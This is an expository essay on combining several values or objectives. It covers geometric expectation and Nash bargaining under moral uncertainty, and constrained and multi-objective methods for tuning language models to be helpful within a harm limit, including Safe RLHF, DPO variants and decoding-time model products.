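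With equal shares, this rule is the same as the product used in the kidney example, where a planner tosses a coin. Here too, the agent has to average each value over chance before combining them.

Garrabrant points out that a weighted sum needs the shares and a common scale for the values, while the geometric expectation needs the shares and a zero point for each value. The geometric expectation needs no common scale because multiplying one value's scores by a thousand multiplies every option's total by the same amount. The zero points matter a lot. If the world-saving value already scored 0.5 when the agent only played, the best chance of working would fall from two thirds to one half.

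If the world-saving scores are multiplied by 1.5 and the gaming scores by 3, the bargain also maximizes the weighted sum, but so does every other choice of odds. The same tie occurs in the two-state problem at the correct multiplier.

Garrabrant finds the same pattern in *Thompson sampling*, a learning method that picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. The randomness helps the agent explore. Without it, an agent that thinks wolves may lie along a path might never take the path, and so never learn that there are no wolves. But this advantage doesn't carry over easily to values, since an agent learns little about how much video games should count by spending an afternoon playing them.

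### Why Garrabrant gives up an axiom

An agent that strictly prefers a lottery to everything in it violates the independence axiom, one of the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms behind expected utility. Garrabrant openly rejects this axiom.

The argument uses the example of a married couple deciding together where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob has a stronger preference for Boston. Bob may also get a job in California. Living there would suit him far better than either city, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston. Suppose they have equal shares and the following utilities.

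| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alice | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 4 | 10 |

If California is not an option, they choose Boston, where the product of their utilities is 8, compared with 3 for Atlanta. Now suppose Bob has an 80% chance of the job. If they fall back on Boston, Alice's expected utility is 2 and Bob's is 8.8, for a product of 17.6. If they fall back on Atlanta, their expected utilities are 2.2 and 8.2, for a product of 18.04. So they plan on Atlanta, because Bob already does well in most of the possible futures.

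Suppose Bob doesn't get the job, and someone offers to switch the couple to Boston for a penny. An agent that ignored the past would pay, even though it had already planned on Atlanta, and would lose money through its inconsistency. Garrabrant's couple refuse because they still take into account the futures in which Bob got the job. Epstein and Segal's planner also kept to a plan after a coin toss by taking into account what could have happened.

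The couple's plan may not be fair. The job in California doesn't benefit Bob once he has failed to get it, and he still minds Atlanta more than Alice minds Boston. If he could pay her to accept Boston, both might be better off than under their plan. Garrabrant assumes that adequate compensation isn't available for so large a decision.

Broome keeps the axiom by describing outcomes in more detail, and that also works here. "Boston, after an 80% chance of California fell through" and "Boston, when California was never possible" become different outcomes, so an ordinary utility function can rank the first below Atlanta and the second above it.

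This approach requires very detailed descriptions of outcomes, though. With the utilities above, the couple fall back on Boston if the chance of California is below one third and on Atlanta if it is above two thirds. In between, they toss a weighted coin. The description of each outcome therefore has to include the odds of a job offer that never came, and sometimes the odds of the coin. The couple would also need a way to work out all these utilities, such as the geometric rule.

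### When the values are moral theories

Someone who is unsure which moral theory is true faces a similar problem, but has *credences*, or degrees of belief, in the theories instead of shares. The most popular approach is to *maximize expected choiceworthiness*. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is the strength of the moral reasons for it if that theory is true. For each option, the decision-maker multiplies its choiceworthiness under each theory by their credence in that theory and adds the results. They then pick the option with the highest total. This is linear scalarization with credences as weights.

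Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* gives an example that shows the appeal of maximizing expected choiceworthiness, the average of an option's scores weighted by credence in each theory. One theory, with a credence of 51%, gives three options scores of 10, 9 and −10. The other, with 49%, gives them −10, 9 and 10. The first option is best under the likelier theory, but its expected choiceworthiness is only 0.2, compared with 9 for the middle option. Picking a theory at random, with probabilities equal to the credences, and following it has an expected score of almost zero.

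The sum makes sense only if the theories share a scale. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, *Ergo*, 2025) compares an absolutist theory that sorts acts into permitted and forbidden with a kind of utilitarianism that only ranks outcomes as better or worse. It is hard to see how the two could be put on a common scale.

A shared scale has its own problem, which critics call *fanaticism*. In a case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a donor can save a child from malaria or fund missionaries for a religion the donor thinks is almost certainly false. Suppose the donor gives the religion a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and its teachings imply that saving a soul is worth as much as saving a billion lives. Funding the missionaries then has about a thousand times the expected choiceworthiness of saving the child. Philosophers disagree about whether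 this result is a mistake or an uncomfortable truth.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes *normalization*, which tries to solve the problem of scale. The decision-maker rescales each theory's scores so that all the theories have the same spread, such as an equal gap between their best and worst options or an equal variance. This also stops the missionaries from winning, because a saved soul now counts for no more within its theory than a saved life does within the other.

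### Bargaining between theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, model moral theories as parties to a negotiation. Let $u_i(a)$ be the expected score of option $a$ under theory $i$, $p_i$ the credence in that theory, and $d_i$ the theory's score for the *disagreement point*, the result if the parties reach no deal. The *Nash bargaining solution*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the option or lottery that maximizes

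$$\prod_i \big(u_i(a) - d_i\big)^{p_i}.$$

This is the geometric expectation, with each theory's zero set at the disagreement point. It needs no common scale, but someone has to choose the disagreement point. Since moral theories don't actually negotiate, there is no fact about what would happen if talks broke down. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, including the worst available score under each theory and the result of following a theory picked at random, weighted by credence.

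With two opposed options and the worst scores as the disagreement point, the solution is a lottery that gives each option a probability equal to the credence in the theory that favors it, as with Garrabrant's agent. A good compromise option makes the lottery unnecessary. If three options score (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) under the two theories, the compromise beats every other option and lottery as long as each theory has a credence of at least 30%.

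One of their examples concerns a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. Suppose he gives the two theories equal credence. He has three serious applications and a fourth that proposes to inject rats with random chemicals in the hope of curing migraines. The normalized sum in the table sets each theory's worst available option to 0 and its best to 1, and the Nash product uses each theory's worst score as the disagreement point.

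| Grant | Score: all animals / humans only | Normalized sum, three options | Nash product, three options | Normalized sum, four options | Nash product, four options |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 / 10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.93 | 600 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 / 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Local disease eradication | 15 / 9 | 0.70 | 45 | 0.91 | 585 |
| Rat experiments | −50 / 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

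With three applications, both methods choose disease eradication. Adding a hopeless fourth, the rat experiments, makes both switch to cash, because it stretches the all-animals scale so far that the difference between the good grants hardly counts on it. Both methods choose disease eradication again if Abdullah ignores options that aren't Pareto-optimal when he sets the scale or the disagreement point.

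Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that the two methods behave alike in many other respects. Bargaining is somewhat less prone to fanaticism than expected choiceworthiness, but it is not immune. Suppose one theory has a credence of 99% and another has 1%, and each assigns 1 to its own favourite option and 0 to the other's. If the disagreement point scores −200 under the likely theory and −0.01 under the unlikely one, the bargaining formula selects the unlikely theory's favourite, because the disagreement point is so much worse under the likely theory.

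The 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* tentatively concluded that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, partly because of how bargaining treats lotteries and partly how it divides up decisions. The published version (2024) leaves the comparison open.

### Splitting the money instead of drawing lots

Many moral choices concern money or time, which people can divide. Suppose a donor has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar does five times as much good for deworming as for soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory that reverses this. If $d$ is the percentage that goes to deworming, Kaczmarek and colleagues calculate an expected choiceworthiness of $260 + 0.8d$, so the donor should give everything to deworming.

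Many people would rather split the money 60 to 40. Kaczmarek and colleagues call this *Proportionality*, and report that the billionaire donors Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna appear to give this way. The Nash solution gives the same split if both theories value money in proportion to the amount and the disagreement point is the worst score under each. But it ranks this split equal to a lottery with a 60% chance of sending the whole budget to deworming and a 40% chance of sending it to soup kitchens.

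Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against bargaining, since people who want to split their donations usually don't want to toss a coin to decide where all the money goes. Lloyd is less sure that the indifference is a fault. Either way, as with the cake, a donor who can split the money doesn't need the lottery, and splitting is strictly better if returns diminish. A lottery is better when half measures achieve little, for example when research is worthwhile only as a full-time career.

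Lloyd also objects that the Nash solution penalizes caution. Suppose the 60% theory values donations to its cause by their square root, and the other theory values donations to its own cause in proportion to their size. With the lottery over theories as the disagreement point, the first theory's cause gets only half the money. With the worst scores as the disagreement point, it gets about 43%. It seems odd for a charity's share to depend on a moral theory's attitude to risk, even though a person bargaining for themselves might accept less to avoid a risk.

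Lloyd's alternative, the *property rights theory*, treats each moral theory as an economic agent that owns a share of the decision-maker's money and time equal to the decision-maker's credence in that theory. Each agent can spend its share or trade it. If one theory favours doing climate research and the other favours donating to global health, the climate agent can use its money and wages to buy working hours from the health agent. The person then does more research and donates everything to global health. If research is possible only full time and the climate agent can't afford all the hours, the person might instead take a well-paid job and split the donations between the two causes in proportion to credence, which again avoids a lottery.

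Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, had proposed a similar division of resources. Kaczmarek and colleagues combine the idea with the Nash formula, using the proportional split as the disagreement point. The split therefore stands unless every theory's representative can gain from a deal. In one case, a donor is equally torn between a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. Splitting the money between fertility and contraception charities achieves nothing under either theory, since the effects cancel. Both representatives prefer to give it all to a malaria charity, which scores 3 under each theory instead of 0.

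When a choice can't be divided, each representative gets a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the credence in their theory. The representatives can make deals before the draw. Suppose two theories have equal credence, and options A, B and C score (10, 10), (20, 5) and (16, 8) under them. The first theory's representative wants B and the second's wants A, so a draw between those two options has expected scores of 15 and 7.5. Both representatives do better by agreeing on C.

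Sometimes no deal is possible. Suppose someone has a 10% credence that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and a 90% credence that this would be wrong. Under the lottery, there is a 10% chance that they push him. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether this is acceptable. They therefore offer a second version, in which the representatives bargain as if the lottery were real, but the person then takes whichever action it would be most likely to select. That saves the man, but a theory with a 10% credence then has no influence on choices of this kind, however many the person faces.

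### One decision at a time or all at once

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's other objection concerns Jenny, who has two unrelated choices. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must donate either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help local homeless people. She is equally torn between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The table gives the utilitarian score first.

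| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10 / −10 | 9 / 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9 / −9 | −10 / 10 |

If Jenny treats the choices separately, the bargain in each is to flip a fair coin. All four combinations are then equally likely, and the expected score is 0 under both theories. If she treats them as one choice, the bargain is to let two die and reduce extinction risk. This scores 9 under both theories because each loses only on the issue where it has little at stake.

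Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think expected choiceworthiness has no direct counterpart to this problem. They are right if the scale stays fixed across decisions. But if Jenny normalizes the theories separately for each choice, the theories' stakes become equal and both choices end in ties, so she can miss the same trade when using a normalized sum.

Ideally, Jenny would bargain over a plan for her whole life, but nobody can work one out, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think any smaller grouping of decisions is arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that she should consider every plan she can decide on now. She can easily decide on both choices together, but not on the rest of her life. Their rule is sensible in practice, though it means that two people with the same credences and options could get different advice because one is better at planning.

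Garrabrant's agent shows that a bargain can also be too wide. Suppose the agent could be in any of five equally likely worlds, and the same amount of work does one unit of good in the first world, two in the second, and so on up to five. The table gives the share of its time the agent should spend working under three kinds of bargain.

| World | Separate bargain in each world | One bargain, one gaming value | One bargain, a gaming value for each world |
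|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 67% | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 67% | 100% | 80% |
| Total good from work | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Total play, in full-time units | 1.67 | 2 | 2.28 |

The single bargain in the third column improves both totals, because the agent works where work does the most good and plays elsewhere. But in three of the five worlds it never plays. Garrabrant thinks this misrepresents the agent's wish to play, which is a wish to play in the actual world and isn't satisfied by games in worlds that don't exist. The last column therefore divides the one-third share equally among five gaming values, one for each world. The agent still works more where work matters more, but it spends at least a fifth of its time on games in every world.

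## A helpful language model under a harm limit

Chatbot designers have used both fixed weights and limits to make a language model helpful without making it harmful. They usually start from *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and a network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The designers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

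A single preference score hides the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is more harmless, so anyone choosing the better response must first decide how much each quality counts.

### Separate models for help and harm

Dai and colleagues therefore had annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for each quality. They agreed with one another on 69% of the helpfulness judgments and 67% of the safety judgments, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

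The helpfulness rankings went into a reward model. The harm rankings and safety labels went into a second network, the *cost model*, which should give unsafe answers a positive cost and safe answers a negative one. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but reinforcement learning has no easy way to guarantee that for all possible answers. They limited the average instead:

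$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le -d.$$

They set $d$ to 0 in the first round of training and to 3 in the next two, so the average answer had to be well inside the safe region in those two rounds. They enforced the limit by primal-dual training with a Lagrange multiplier λ.

The starting model was Alpaca-7B, a small open model that gave harmful answers to 53% of the evaluation prompts. After three rounds of training, the rate fell to 2.45%. Researchers added new attack prompts in the second and third rounds. Human judges also found the final model much more helpful. Its gains on the Elo scale, used to rate chess players, correspond to beating the original in about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

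Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the moving multiplier in comparisons judged by GPT-4.

A weighted sum could still work here, because the multiplier is itself a weight and has some value when training ends. In the two-state problem, knowing the right multiplier was not enough, because every policy scored the same at that value. Language-model training usually includes a KL penalty, which removes the tie.

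### One best policy for each multiplier

The KL penalty grows as a model's answer probabilities move away from those of a *reference model*, usually the same model before this stage of training. Designers use the penalty to keep the language fluent and to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward model.

For a given prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$, and let $r_\lambda(y) = r(y) - \lambda c(y)$ be its net reward. With a penalty of strength β, the designer maximizes

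$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r_\lambda(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by the exponential of the answer's net reward over β, then rescales:

$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r_\lambda(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r_\lambda(y)/\beta}.$$

To see why, take logarithms of this formula and solve for the net reward, which gives $r_\lambda(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\lambda(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta \log Z$. Putting that into the score leaves

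$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_\lambda(y)}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi_\lambda$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. So $\pi_\lambda$ scores higher than every other policy.

The scalarization fallacy therefore does not arise in this kind of problem. If some policy keeps harm strictly below the limit, the best policy within the limit also maximizes the weighted score at the right multiplier. Only one policy maximizes that score, so a designer who finds the right multiplier and solves the weighted problem also solves the constrained one.

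In the two-state problem, suppose $b = 3/4$, the reference policy stays on the left with probability 1/2, and β is 0.1. At a multiplier of 1, the best policy now stays with probability 1/2, which breaks the limit. At a multiplier of about 1.07, it stays with probability 2/3, which meets the limit exactly.

The penalized problem differs slightly from the original, though, because its solution also depends on the reference model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives an example with two answers, one helpful but risky and the other safe. The limit allows the risky answer at most 30% of the time, which is how often the reference model already gives it. At a multiplier of 1, both answers have the same net reward, so only the penalty keeps the risky answer at 30%.

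A unique optimum can still be sensitive to the multiplier. The penalty strength in that example is 0.05, so lowering the multiplier from 1 to 0.95 raises the share of risky answers from 30% to about 54%. With a stronger penalty, the share would change less, but the model would also stay closer to the reference where it should move away from it.

### Three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two goals. The reference model gives each answer with equal probability, and β is 0.1. Like the mining company's poor compromise, C falls below the straight line between A and B.

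With equal weights, A, B and C have net rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing by β and taking exponentials gives $e^5$, $e^5$ and $e^4$, so A and B are each about 2.7 times as likely as C.

| Policy | Chance of A / B / C | Average reward | KL charge | Penalized score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Optimum for equal weights | 42% / 42% / 16% | 0.484 | 0.008 | 0.476 |
| Reference model, unchanged | 33% / 33% / 33% | 0.467 | 0 | 0.467 |
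| Even lottery over the two single-goal optima | 49.9% / 49.9% / 0.2% | 0.500 | 0.039 | 0.461 |
| Always A | 100% / 0 / 0 | 0.500 | 0.110 | 0.390 |
| Always C | 0 / 0 / 100% | 0.400 | 0.110 | 0.290 |

Optimizing the weighted objective works better than the lottery over the single-goal optima. The lottery has a higher average reward, but it almost never gives answer C, and the KL penalty for that exceeds the gain in reward. The lottery even scores below the unchanged reference model.

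However, the winning policy is itself largely a lottery, giving A or B at even odds 84% of the time. Without the penalty, every mix of A and B would tie at 0.5, including always giving A. The penalty selects the even split because the reference model gives A and B equal probability.

No lottery can beat this policy on the penalized score, because a lottery's combined output is also a distribution over the same answers. A lottery over "always A", "always B" and "always C" with probabilities of 42%, 42% and 16% would get the same score, but the designer would have to solve the weighted problem first to find those probabilities.

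The lottery's score also depends on how the KL penalty is applied. The table applies it to the combined output, which is what users see if the system draws a new policy for each prompt. Each single-goal model gives its most likely answer 99.7% of the time, which is far from the reference. Penalizing the two models separately and averaging the penalties lowers the lottery's score to about 0.392. This method makes more sense if the penalty is meant to stop each model from exploiting errors in its reward model.

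The weights are also easier to use than they were for the mining company, because raising the first goal's weight from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the chance of A only from 38% to 46%. If C were a better compromise, scoring (0.6, 0.6), it would become the most likely answer, at 58%.

### What a network can learn

The uniqueness proof assumes that the policy can be any distribution over answers. A finite network can represent only some of these distributions, and its score is generally not a concave function of its parameters, so training may stop at a policy that is only locally best.

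A lottery can then regain its advantage. Suppose training could reach only the two single-goal optima in the three-answer example. Each scores about 0.392 with equal weights, while an even lottery over them scores 0.461 on its combined output. The same situation arises in the narrow networks that Hu and colleagues studied.

Training can also circle around the optimum even when it is unique. The penalty makes the score strongly concave in the answer probabilities, but the score is still linear in the multiplier. In Li and colleagues' two-answer example, ordinary primal-dual training with steps of 0.6 spirals away from the solution, while their optimistic version converges.

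For updates made directly to the answer probabilities, they prove that the error in the final policy and multiplier shrinks geometrically. For networks, they prove convergence only to a neighborhood of the solution, and only under several assumptions about the network. The size of that neighborhood depends on how accurately each update approximates the ideal one.

Li and colleagues also trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues had released. The optimistic version met the safety limit and earned competitive rewards, while the ordinary version was less safe. But Li and colleagues chose large steps to make the ordinary method unstable. In the two-answer example, reducing the multiplier's step from 0.6 to 0.2 is enough for ordinary training to spiral slowly inward from a nearby start, because the KL penalty damps the cycle. The experiment shows that the optimistic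 method can work with large steps, but not that a carefully tuned ordinary method would fail.

### Other ways to find the weight

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses the formula for the best policy in reverse. It calculates an answer's reward from how far the trained model has raised that answer's probability above its probability under the reference model. Designers can then train the language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

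A harm limit complicates this, because annotators compare answers on helpfulness and on harm, but not on the net reward. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, first train a model on the helpfulness comparisons alone. Its probabilities supply the rewards. They then rearrange the formula to express each answer's cost as

$$c(y) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\lambda(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta \log Z\right),$$

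and fit a second model to the harm comparisons. The unknown $\log Z$ cancels when they compare two answers to the same prompt. This takes two trained models instead of Safe RLHF's three, which saves a lot of memory.

As with ordinary primal-dual training, their guarantee applies to a policy lottery, which here chooses among the models from all the training rounds with equal probability.

The main version they tested uses a fixed weight of 1, 2, 3 or 4 instead of a changing multiplier. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, it outperformed all the existing methods they compared. On Safe RLHF's test set, it outperformed most of them at weights of 2 or more, but Dai and colleagues' final model remained better. The scores came from Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models, which may favor a model trained with the same family of scorers.

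Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep the penalty weight fixed but charge only for the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[c] - d\big).$$

Here $d$ is the highest average cost allowed. A policy gets no credit for an average cost below $d$, so this is not a linear weighting. Without a KL penalty, any fixed weight above 1 on the shortfall in the second reward makes staying with probability 2/3 the only optimal choice in the two-state problem. Staying less often adds a shortfall penalty larger than the gain, and staying more often loses value without reducing that penalty.

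Pandit and colleagues' theorem bounds how far the policy can exceed the harm limit when the penalty weight is large. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective must score at least as well on it as the best policy within the limit, so it can exceed the limit by at most the range of possible rewards divided by the weight. If rewards span one unit and the weight is 100, the excess is at most 0.01. In practice, they use a moderate weight chosen by experiment.

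They also replaced Safe RLHF's cost model, which learns from both rankings and safety labels. Five answers to one prompt give ten pairwise comparisons but only five safety labels, so the rankings can push a safe answer's cost above zero because the other answers are safer. They found that the model also reacted to alarming words, flagging an answer that told a novelist to call a locksmith. They trained their own cost model only on safe and unsafe labels, and it agreed much more closely with human judges.

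Across 1,172 prompts, people preferred the new system's answers to Safe RLHF's, with win rates of 54% for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, counting ties as half a win. Pandit and colleagues changed the penalty and the cost model together, so the improvement could have come from either or both. The better cost model may well matter more, since limiting average cost achieves little if the cost estimates are wrong.

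A designer can also find the weight without retraining the language model. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) sample several answers to each of a small set of prompts from the reference model and score them for reward and cost. They reweight these samples to estimate the average cost at any multiplier. Raising the multiplier never raises the average cost, so a simple search finds the multiplier at which the average cost equals the limit.

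The system then uses *best-of-N* sampling: it draws N answers to each new prompt and returns the one with the highest net reward. In tests on two models with about three billion parameters each, weights smaller than the calibrated one led to answers that exceeded the harm limit, while larger weights met the limit but made the answers less helpful. One fixed weight was therefore enough, once the researchers had calculated it instead of trying a few values.

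Best-of-N only approximates the reweighted policy. In the three-answer example, drawing four answers with equal weights returns C only if all four are C, which happens about 1% of the time, compared with 16% under the reweighted policy. The choice of N therefore has some of the same effect as the penalty strength, and the calibrated multiplier may not be exactly right for every N.

Best-of-N gave the best trade-off of the methods that leave the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF did better overall. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, changing the weight hardly affected best-of-N's scores. GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated reward and cost models. A judge that partly merges the two qualities is poorly suited to measuring their trade-off, which is also a reason to be cautious about Dai and colleagues' comparison with fixed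 weights.

### What an average allows

All these methods limit average cost. Since safe answers have negative costs, very safe answers can offset unsafe ones.

Suppose every answer from a safe policy has a harm score of −1 and every answer from an unsafe policy has a score of 9. A lottery that picks the unsafe policy one time in ten has an average score of zero, so it meets a limit of zero. If the system draws a policy for each conversation, a tenth of conversations are unsafe throughout. This can also happen under a lower limit. With scores of −5 and 15, the same odds give an average of −3, the limit in Safe RLHF's later rounds.

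A single network can also offset unsafe answers to some prompts with safe answers to others. If 99% of prompts are harmless questions whose answers have a cost of −1, and the rest are requests for weapons whose answers have a cost of 50, the average cost is about −0.5. Limiting the average cost for each prompt would stop recipes from offsetting bomb instructions. But this would require a separate multiplier for each prompt, and safe answers to a prompt could still offset occasional unsafe answers to the same prompt.

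A per-answer limit stops safe answers from offsetting harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this offsetting "safety compensation" and prevents it by replacing each negative cost with zero before averaging. The average can then be zero only if every answer is safe. In the lottery with costs of −1 and 9, this average is 0.9, which fails the limit. Pandit and colleagues' penalty would be zero because they average the costs before checking whether they exceed the limit.

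Late in training, about a third of Safe RLHF's answers in each batch were still unsafe, compared with a few under the per-answer limit. This shows that a model can meet an average limit while giving many unsafe answers. The one-third figure isn't directly comparable with Dai and colleagues' 2.45%, which came from an evaluation set after three rounds.

A strict per-answer limit conflicts with the KL penalty. The reweighted policy gives some probability to every answer that the reference model could give, so no finite multiplier removes unsafe answers completely. Suppose the reference model gives two equally helpful answers equally often, but one is unsafe, with a cost of 1, and the other has no cost. With λ at 1 and β at 0.1, the reweighted policy is about 22,000 times less likely to give the unsafe answer. If the unsafe answer's reward is 0.9 higher, it is only about 2.7 times less likely.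 Pandit and colleagues also avoid per-answer limits because they expect training against the worst violation to be brittle.

Between these extremes, a designer can constrain the shape of the cost distribution. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) aims for *first-order stochastic dominance*, which means the new model is no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given level of cost. The method sorts each model's costs from lowest to highest and compares them at each rank. The paper reports that its answers are safer than Safe RLHF's, including on harmful requests from outside the training data, and that its helpfulness is competitive.

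Their training constraint is weaker than dominance, as they acknowledge. It adds up the improvements at the ranks where the new model has lower costs, but doesn't subtract anything where its costs are higher. Suppose every answer from the reference model has a cost of 1. A new model with a cost of 0 on 99% of answers and 20 on the rest gets an improvement of 0.99, even though the remaining 1% are far worse than the reference model's. The designer can guard against this by giving more weight to the highest ranks. With all the weight on the worst 1%, the new model's improvement is zero.

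Limits on the worst answers also change how lotteries behave, because a lottery's score is no longer the average of its policies' scores. With costs of −1 and 9 and a 10% chance of the unsafe policy, the worst tenth of the lottery's answers has an average cost of 9, while the weighted average of the two policies' own worst tenths is zero. If the designer requires the lottery's worst tenth to have an average cost of zero or less, the highest allowed chance of the unsafe policy falls from 10% to 1%.

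## Language models tuned for several goals at once

A harm limit works when the designer can say how much harm is too much. Many goals have no natural limit, and users want different balances of them. A developer can train a model on a weighted sum of rewards, but each new set of weights normally requires another training run. Training one model per goal and combining the models afterwards takes less compute. The developer could average the parameters of a helpful model and a harmless one, multiply their output probabilities, or pick one of them at random for each prompt.

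### The product of single-goal models

Multiplication has the strongest theoretical support. Under a KL penalty, it gives exactly the policy that training on the weighted reward aims for. Suppose each single-goal model is the KL-penalized optimum for its own reward, $\pi_i(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r_i(y)/\beta}/Z_i$, with the same reference model and the same penalty strength β. Now raise each model's probability to the power of its weight, with weights that add to 1, and multiply:

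$$\prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{\,\sum_i w_i r_i(y)/\beta}}{\prod_i Z_i^{w_i}}.$$

The powers of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ combine into a single $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ because the weights add to 1, and the denominator is the same for every answer. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 therefore gives the KL-penalized optimum for the weighted reward. This requires no further training or access to the reward models.

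*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this identity for *multi-objective decoding*, which combines the models' probabilities as they generate text. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula and adds a way to choose the weights.

A lottery between two models gives an answer a good chance if either model does, while a weighted product of their probabilities does so only if both do. Suppose one model gives three answers probabilities of 0.59, 0.01 and 0.40, and the other gives them 0.01, 0.59 and 0.40. An even lottery produces the third answer 40% of the time and each of the others 30%. With equal weights, the product before rescaling is about 0.077, 0.077 and 0.40, so the third answer comes up 72% of the time.

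If the reference model gives all three answers equally often and β is 0.1, the probabilities imply rewards of about (0.41, 0), (0, 0.41) and (0.37, 0.37). The third, shared answer is a good compromise because it scores almost as high on each goal as the best answer for that goal. The product's penalized score is 0.292, compared with 0.269 for the lottery. But the product would give the same boost to an evasive answer if both reward models wrongly scored it highly.

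These results depend on the type of penalty. Under a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the square of the ratio between the model's probabilities and the reference model's, the best probability for each answer is a linear function of its reward, as long as no probability falls to zero. In that case, a lottery over the single-goal models, which averages their probabilities, is exactly optimal for the averaged reward.

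Shi and colleagues advise against penalties that let a model drop some answers completely, because the model's probabilities then don't show how good those answers were. Their example uses no penalty at all. Of four possible answers, two score (1, −1) and (−1, 1) on the two goals. One of the other two scores (0.5, 0.5) and the other scores (0, 0). Each single-goal model always gives the answer that scores 1 on its goal, so its outputs are the same whichever of the other two answers is the good compromise. No method that combines only these models can therefore be sure of picking the right one. A KL penalty keeps every answer's probability above zero, which preserves the information about how good each answer is.

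### Where the identity breaks down

Much of that information is in very small probabilities, which are hard to learn accurately. In the discussion of harm limits, answers A, B and C scored (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). The model tuned for the first goal gives B only 0.0045% of the time. If this model and the one tuned for the second goal are both exact, their product recovers the weighted optimum of 42% A, 42% B and 16% C. If training makes the first model's probability for B ten times too low, B's share of the product falls to 19%, even though the error would barely change the first model's own answers.

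The identity applies to whole answers, but a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose two models each start with X half the time and Y half the time. After X, one continues with "a" 99% of the time and the other with "b" 99% of the time. After Y, both continue with "c". If we multiply their probabilities over whole answers, the result starts with Y 83% of the time, because the models differ so much after X. If we multiply token by token, it starts with Y only 50% of the time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working at the token level may lower performance.

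Their method also takes the token with the highest combined probability at every step. This is reasonable for finding one good answer, but it removes the randomness from the optimum. In the three-answer example, it would always give A or always give B, depending on how it broke the tie.

Averaging parameters has weaker support. Shi and colleagues prove that, under a KL penalty and for some networks, no average of the single-goal models' parameters gives the best policy for the weighted reward. This rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that averaging usually fails.

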